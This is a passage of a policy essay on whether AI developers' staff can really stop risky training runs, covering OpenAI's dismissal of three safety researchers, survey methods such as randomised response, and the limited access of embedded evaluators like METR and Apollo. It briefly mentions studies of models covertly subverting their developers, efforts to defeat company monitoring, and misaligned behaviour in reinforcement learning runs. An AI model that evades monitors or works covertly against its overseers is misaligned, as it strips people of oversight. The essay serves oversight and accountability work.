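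Korbak says OpenAI told him that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He says he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings to colleagues that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

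OpenAI rejects this account. In a 9 October statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter covered. It said that the firings were not about safety concerns and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising them. The company did not specify what the three had done, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

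Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, that they had worked on safety, or that they had raised concerns while they were there. OpenAI itself praised their willingness to "speak up and challenge ideas". The reason for the dismissals is disputed, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. A company could cite confidentiality as a pretext for removing troublesome researchers, but it might also say little about a real leak, to protect the secrets or avoid a lawsuit.

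An independent reviewer could make progress on this question without publishing any secrets. She could check whether the policy existed in writing before the researchers shared the material, whether they had permission to share it, and when the investigation began. She could also check what happened to other employees who shared similar material. OpenAI's explanation would be more believable if it had dismissed people for similar conduct when they had raised no concerns, and much less believable if it had usually reminded them of the rules instead.

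None of the three has said publicly that they tried to halt a run and were refused, so the dismissals are not a documented case of an overruled request. They matter because of what other employees may conclude from them. Wang wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Engineers could become more cautious without being sure that Wang is right. Even one who believes OpenAI's account might keep quiet, because she doesn't know which conduct breached the company's trust and so can't be sure of avoiding it.

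Suppose OpenAI resembled the earlier example, in which staff invoked the right on 50% of the halt occasions they noticed and the use rate was about 41%. If the dismissals reduced that 50% to 40%, the use rate would fall to about 32%, even though OpenAI had changed neither its rules nor its treatment of requests. There is no published evidence on the real size of this effect. OpenAI could measure it by surveying staff with a method that protects their answers, ideally one it had used before October.

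Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far OpenAI has shown little sign of pulling back from outside assessors in general. METR and Redwood Research published their review of its internal systems later that month, and OpenAI has announced agreements with four outside evaluators. But staff could become more guarded when talking to assessors even if the company keeps its contracts with them.

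### What earlier insiders have described

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had left OpenAI by May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team responsible for controlling future, more capable systems, complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built human-level AI.

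The complaint about computing power is the most useful part of this testimony for an outsider because it includes a figure that someone could check against OpenAI's records. The other complaints are opinions about priorities from people who were well placed to judge, but they don't describe a particular occasion when someone wanted work stopped.

Kokotajlo later made a more specific allegation about the Deployment Safety Board, through which OpenAI and Microsoft were supposed to review new models before release. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India, using an early form of OpenAI's GPT-4, without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's technology, then confirmed that they had and that the board had not approved them beforehand. Kokotajlo had heard about the missing approval from others, so outsiders would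 have had reason to doubt his account if Microsoft had not confirmed it.

Helen Toner, the former director, has said it was hard for OpenAI's board to learn whether such checks were working. In a 2024 interview, she said Altman had on several occasions given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In one example, reported by the journalist Keach Hagey in 2025, Altman told directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

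Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board when Toner gave her interview, replied that an outside review had found that product safety concerns did not drive the earlier directors' decision to dismiss Altman. That finding addresses their motives but leaves open whether the information they had received was accurate. Documents can settle the claim about the three approvals, and sworn testimony about them would deserve more weight than an interview because lying under oath is a crime. However, an honest witness can still misremember, and a bypassed approval in 2022 is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles approvals now.

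### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

People who have left a company are freer to criticise it, but some leave angry, and a few may want to promote a new employer or a book. Those who stay have reasons to be generous, because their shares may be worth a great deal if the company does well and they work with the people they would be criticising. Either group may have signed agreements that restrict what they can reveal.

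Staff who left and staff who stayed may also have disagreed from the start. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. Transformer notes that four of the safety-minded people who had left by May 2024 appeared not to have signed it, although one of them, Leike, did call on the board to resign. A survey of remaining staff in summer 2024 would have missed all four, and interviews with prominent leavers would have overrepresented them just as badly.

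This distortion can be large. Suppose that 100 people leave a developer, and that ten of them once had a halt request overruled. Five of those ten speak publicly, along with three of the other 90. Overruled requests would feature in five of the eight public accounts, or 63%, although only 10% of leavers had experienced one. Public accounts could also understate how often requests are overruled. If the developer had offered those ten people generous payments for their silence, the public accounts might mention no overruled requests.

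A witness who gives up something valuable to speak is harder to dismiss. Kokotajlo said that he gave up equity in OpenAI so he could criticise it later. This makes it unlikely that he criticised the company for money, but he could still be wrong, and sincere people often disagree about safety.

Even an unbiased witness usually sees only part of a decision. The Chevron employee who gave his opinion and walked away could describe his own warning but not the discussion that followed. An AI engineer whose request went to a management meeting may conclude that executives ignored it, when they had spent two hours on it and found the alert was false. Her manager may remember the meeting but not how reluctant she was to raise the matter. An investigator needs both accounts, and preferably anything the two wrote at the time.

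### Asking about the last time

A better study would try to interview everyone who had left the relevant teams over the past two years. The company should release them from any confidentiality terms that would prevent them from answering. An outside organisation should do the interviews and keep the names to itself. A random sample of current staff should answer the same questions, because former staff can't describe what happened after they left and may have left for reasons connected with their answers.

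The main question would be, "When did you last want work stopped, and what happened?" Krackow and Blass (1995) used this approach in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sending 500 registered nurses questionnaires that asked each to recall the most recent time she had carried out or refused an order that she thought might harm a patient. The nurses recalled what they had done instead of predicting how brave they would be. Asking for the most recent case also makes it harder for people to choose their most dramatic or flattering story.

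Memory is still unreliable, and people may remember objecting more firmly than they did. The follow-up questions should therefore ask for details that someone can check.

| Question | What the answer could reveal | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| When did you last want work stopped or delayed because of a risk? | A halt occasion missing from the register | Alerts and computing logs from that date |
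| Whom did you tell, and what words did you use? | Whether a worry became a request | Messages and meeting notes |
| What happened to the work over the next day? | Whether anyone stopped it, and for how long | Computing logs |
| If you told nobody, why not? | Fear, doubt or a practical obstacle | Accounts from others on the team |
| How did your job change over the following year? | Possible retaliation | Records of pay, promotion and transfers |

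The first question doesn't use the words "halt right" because people may not think of what they did as a formal stop. Interviewers should also accept the answer "never" without pressing for a better story. If most engineers who have worked on risky runs for three years have never wanted one stopped, either the runs were safe or the engineers were missing the dangers, and the alerts could help show which.

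Staff may have wanted a halt when the conditions for one weren't met, so someone should compare each event they describe with the written conditions that applied at the time, preferably without knowing how management responded. Otherwise, a reviewer who knows that the run turned out safely may conclude too easily that it didn't need to be stopped.

Checking a staff member's account of events can expose them as the source. If an investigator asks for the logs of one run from a particular day, managers may guess who has been talking. She could instead request the records of every large run over several months and find the relevant one herself. Interviewers also have to let staff talk privately. According to Transformer, The Washington Post reported that the investigation into Altman's dismissal and return had given employees no way to share information confidentially. An embedded evaluator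 could arrange private conversations if the developer's rules allow them.

Many people will still decline to take part, so the results should show how much their absence might matter. Suppose that 60 of 100 former staff agree to an interview and 12 of them report an overruled request. The published figure might be 20%, but the true share among all 100 could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the missing 40 had one, to 52%, if all of them did. Such a wide range would be a good reason to put more effort into reaching the missing 40, since more interviews with the other 60 would not narrow it.

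### A coin toss that protects the answer

Some employees will not admit that they kept quiet, even in a confidential interview. An engineer who let a dangerous run continue may fear blame as much as retaliation. Randomised response, a method for asking sensitive questions, hides each person's answer but still lets researchers estimate how many kept quiet.

Suppose an investigator asks 400 employees, "In the past year, did you hold back from calling a halt that you thought was warranted?" Each employee tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% of the answers are yes, the investigator can estimate how many people held back.

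About 200 people should have tossed heads and said yes automatically. The 60% amounts to 240 people, so about 40 of the yes answers came from the 200 who tossed tails. That is 20% of them, and because the coin divided the staff at random, about 20% of the whole group probably held back too. In general:

share who held back = 2 × share who said yes − 1

Nobody can tell from a yes whether the person held back or just tossed heads. In this example, only one in three people who said yes had held back, so a manager who saw someone's yes could not reasonably act on it. A no reveals more, because an honest no can come only from someone who tossed tails and hadn't held back, but it is also the answer employees have least reason to hide.

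This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 400 people, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 30%. A direct question would give the same precision with a sixth as many people if they all answered honestly. With 100 people, the range would be about 1% to 39%. The method therefore suits a whole research division much better than a single team. It is also poor at detecting change. If the estimate fell from 20% to 10% the following year, with 400 people each time, the drop could easily be due to chance.

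People also have to follow the instructions. Someone who tosses heads may dislike saying yes to something she did not do, particularly if she suspects her employer is recording the answers. If one in ten of those who toss heads says no instead, the share of yes answers drops from 60% to 55% and the estimate falls from 20% to 10%. An outside organisation should collect the answers, let people use their own coins, and explain beforehand why a yes incriminates nobody.

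A result of 20% would mean that about 80 of the 400 employees had kept quiet at least once, not that staff had kept quiet on 20% of halt occasions. All 80 might have been worried about the same run. Some might have been mistaken about the danger, and others might have kept quiet because they knew a colleague was already calling a halt. The survey can't distinguish these cases because the coin flip protects employees by hiding who kept quiet, so nobody can ask them what happened.

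## What can outside evaluators working inside a developer check?

An embedded evaluator could learn much of what the coin toss hides, such as which runs worried staff. With enough access, she could read an alert, the messages that followed and the manager's reply, check when the job stopped, and talk to the engineer in private.

During OpenAI's breach in September 2026, two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run, and the company's public explanation was "confusion". Embedded evaluators could read internal messages from those hours, which might show that an engineer asked for a halt after ten minutes and a manager told her to wait, or that nobody asked at all. They could also check claims that outsiders have to take on trust. Anthropic's internal schedules would show whether it had planned to start pre-training in November, and its usage logs would show whether researchers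 wait 14 days before using a new frontier model.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators a role like this. In his September essay, quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Amodei said that embedded evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that they could follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, and speak directly to employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". A halt right would fit easily within such a role, but the agreements that followed are narrower, particularly at OpenAI.

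### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic is also encouraging staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. An engineer who wants to describe a refused request can therefore tell the METR team, with Anthropic's general encouragement to share information.

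Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits. Privilege matters most for inspecting halts, because if Anthropic's lawyers were brought into an argument about stopping a run, METR might be unable to read the most revealing part of it. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary business email does not make the email privileged, but evaluators would have trouble challenging a claim of privilege over a message they couldn't see.

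Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute. METR is in the highest tier, and Anthropic cannot veto its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover.

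Anthropic works with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty's tasks include testing models and their safeguards, but Anthropic has not announced that Faculty will examine decisions to stop work. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

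Even a well-placed evaluator may have to leave important evidence out of its public report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first large report after the October announcement, is the source of the estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In response, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

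For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it had described three weeks earlier. METR had been working on the report for some time, so it and Anthropic may have agreed on the terms before the new arrangement began. A report on halts should need fewer redactions, because rivals could learn a lot from how Claude speeds up Anthropic's research but very little from the fact that a manager took 40 minutes to refuse a request.

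### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of what the parties published in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

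Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An unapproved engineer therefore can't tell them privately that her manager refused to stop a run. Few engineers may want to try, because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom say the company objected to their contact with outside groups.

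Suppose ten of a developer's 100 engineers have had a halt request refused. If assessors chose 20 engineers at random, they would have about a 90% chance of reaching at least one of the ten. If the company chose the 20, it could leave out all ten, perhaps unintentionally, because it would naturally suggest the people who know the model best.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The lack of messages makes the approved list more restrictive, since assessors who cannot see who took part in an argument don't know whom to ask for. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or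 intellectual property, and that in many cases it approves each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose this and explain how the gap limits its conclusions. The rule is partly reasonable, because an engineer may misremember an argument. But if a researcher asks her manager for a halt in conversation and he says no, there may be no independent proof, and OpenAI would have to attest that the halt was refused. If it declined, readers might learn that OpenAI had not confirmed something without learning what it was.

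Restrictions like these make a clean report weaker evidence that a halt right is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators who can read messages and talk to anyone would find serious evidence of overruled requests at 70% of developers whose halt right exists only on paper and at 5% of those whose right is real. If they found none, an outsider's confidence that the right is real would rise from 50% to 76%. If restricted evaluators would find such evidence at only 10% and 1%, a clean report from them would raise that confidence from 50% to only 52%.

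OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that they have a way to obtain statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, but while access to an unreleased model is valuable for studying its behaviour, it is little help in finding out whether an executive overruled an engineer.

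### Does anyone have the job of checking halts?

Mowshowitz writes that none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's primary function. The published scopes support his claim that the assessments don't check this.

| Evaluator | What it will assess | Closest it comes to halting |
|---|---|---|
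| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could subvert their developers undetected | Records of flagged behaviour and of interventions in training |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | A planned second assessment, with information on how test results affect release decisions |
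| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Finding faults that might justify a stop |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Practices could include halts |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Faults in safeguards |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons risks | None |

Transluce's second assessment, which the two organisations plan for early 2027, might partly fill the gap. It could show whether a bad test result ever delayed a release, though not whether anyone could stop a training run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring. The 30-minute rule depends on that monitoring, but the test would not show whether staff pause the work when it raises an alert.

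OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz notes that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face break-in as its example. Anyone investigating an incident properly would have to ask who could have stopped it.

The terms at Anthropic leave METR free to examine halts, but METR has not announced that it is doing so. It lists two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one of the section on risks from automated research. METR does not describe either review as a study of who can stop a run, nor does it describe its other listed work at the two companies that way, such as its attempts to defeat their monitoring. The reviewers may have touched on the question, but an outsider cannot treat their general approval or disapproval of a risk assessment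 as a finding about the halt right.

Embedded work can still help to establish when a company's written rules apply. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared METR's November report with Anthropic's safety framework. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that the framework's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed. This was her own reading, and crossing a threshold need not require a halt. However, outsiders now have a specific question to put to Anthropic, which they could not have asked with confidence before METR saw the internal evidence.

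### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic also pays Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. On the day they announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. If it writes a damaging report on Anthropic, it could lose a good relationship with a company whose models its clients may want.

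METR is in a better financial position because it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Gyges argues that it is still too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar personal ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

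The evaluators' own standard for independence may not catch every conflict of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes close ties of money and staff between the AI industry and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in the Forum's independence rules, including an employment check that misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also argues that the rules cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Goodfire's position illustrates a similar problem on a larger scale. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor in that position can hardly ignore the possibility of another offer from its client.

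There is some evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic despite these ties. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was too small and poorly framed. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. It would be harder for METR to report that executives had overruled a request to stop an expensive run, and for Anthropic to keep giving METR access after such a report.

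### What bank examiners have that METR lacks

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluation with banking, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks. The comparison makes the current arrangements for AI look stronger than they are. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and it must by law show them its records. It can also show them privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar law for AI would remove one of the main gaps in METR's access. Bank regulators can also order changes, whereas METR's main power is to publish. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants.

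Large banks also have more examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. But METR's position is better for the public in one respect, because METR can publish, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

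The Wells Fargo case suggests that access alone does not ensure evaluators will investigate warnings. In 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal regulator, later reviewed its own supervision and found that its examiners had learned in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the incentive scheme. The examiners had legal authority and permanent access to the bank, but the regulator found no record that they had investigated the cause. METR's six researchers could similarly hear about several refused halts without connecting them, unless somebody has the specific task of inspecting the halt right.

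### A halt-right inspection, step by step

Such an inspection could work as follows.

1. The inspectors obtain a list of every serious alert in the past year directly from the monitoring software. They compare it with the paging system's records to find any that someone has removed.
2. They draw a random sample themselves, and add every alert from the company's most expensive runs.
3. Two inspectors separately judge whether each alert met the written conditions for a halt. They use only what staff could have known at the time, and they do not yet know what staff did.
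4. They trace each alert to a decision, recording who received it, whether anyone asked for a stop, who decided, when and why. If they find no decision, they record that too.
5. They interview the people involved in private, asking about particular events as described in the previous section. They also interview some uninvolved colleagues, so that managers cannot easily tell who supplied which information.
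6. They check the computing cluster's logs to see whether the job stopped and how soon it restarted.
7. They publish the results, including overruled requests and every refusal of access.

Suppose the company had 240 serious alerts and the inspectors drew 40 at random. They judge that 16 of these were halt occasions. Staff halted the work on nine of them. On four, nobody asked for a halt, on two a manager refused, and on the last the company withheld the records. The use rate in the sample is 56% or 63%, depending on whether staff halted the work in the case with withheld records.

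With only 16 cases, the true rate for the whole year could still be anywhere from about a third to about three quarters. But the inspectors would also know why the work continued in six cases, which a count of halts couldn't show. They could then look closely at the two refusals. If a manager had written that the run was too important to stop, readers would learn more from that sentence than from the percentage.

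The inspectors would also need to look for dangers that raised no alert. METR is already looking for failures in OpenAI's largest run that the company's tests and monitors missed. Inspectors could add each failure to their list and ask whether anyone on the team had noticed it. Interviews would turn up other cases, such as a researcher's worry that a test was too easy.

The random sample looks manageable. If each of the 40 alerts took four working days, checking them would take 160 days of work, or about four months for two people. Krell is probably right that six people cannot audit everything at Anthropic, but they could inspect its halts. Sampling would also make them less dependent on AI to read the records, because people can read 40 case files themselves. When two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site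 and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. The Indian Express reports that the companies feared evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working inside two developers at once. This seems reasonable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

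Another proposal would have company employees watch the evaluators work. An observer might be acceptable while an evaluator reads source code, but no engineer will describe a refused request with an observer in the room. The evaluators could protect secrets in their report by describing a job as "one of the ten largest runs" instead of stating its size. They could also let the company correct factual errors before publication, but not change the conclusions.

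The terms for publishing a company's refusals to provide records or interviews should be in writing before the inspection starts, because the company has most reason to withhold records once it knows which cases the inspectors have sampled. METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access, which would cover much of what inspectors need. Inspectors should also report how many records and interviews the company refused, and for which kinds of run. A company might have a good reason to withhold one file in 40, but if it withheld the files on all of its largest runs, the inspectors could say almost nothing about the halts that matter most.
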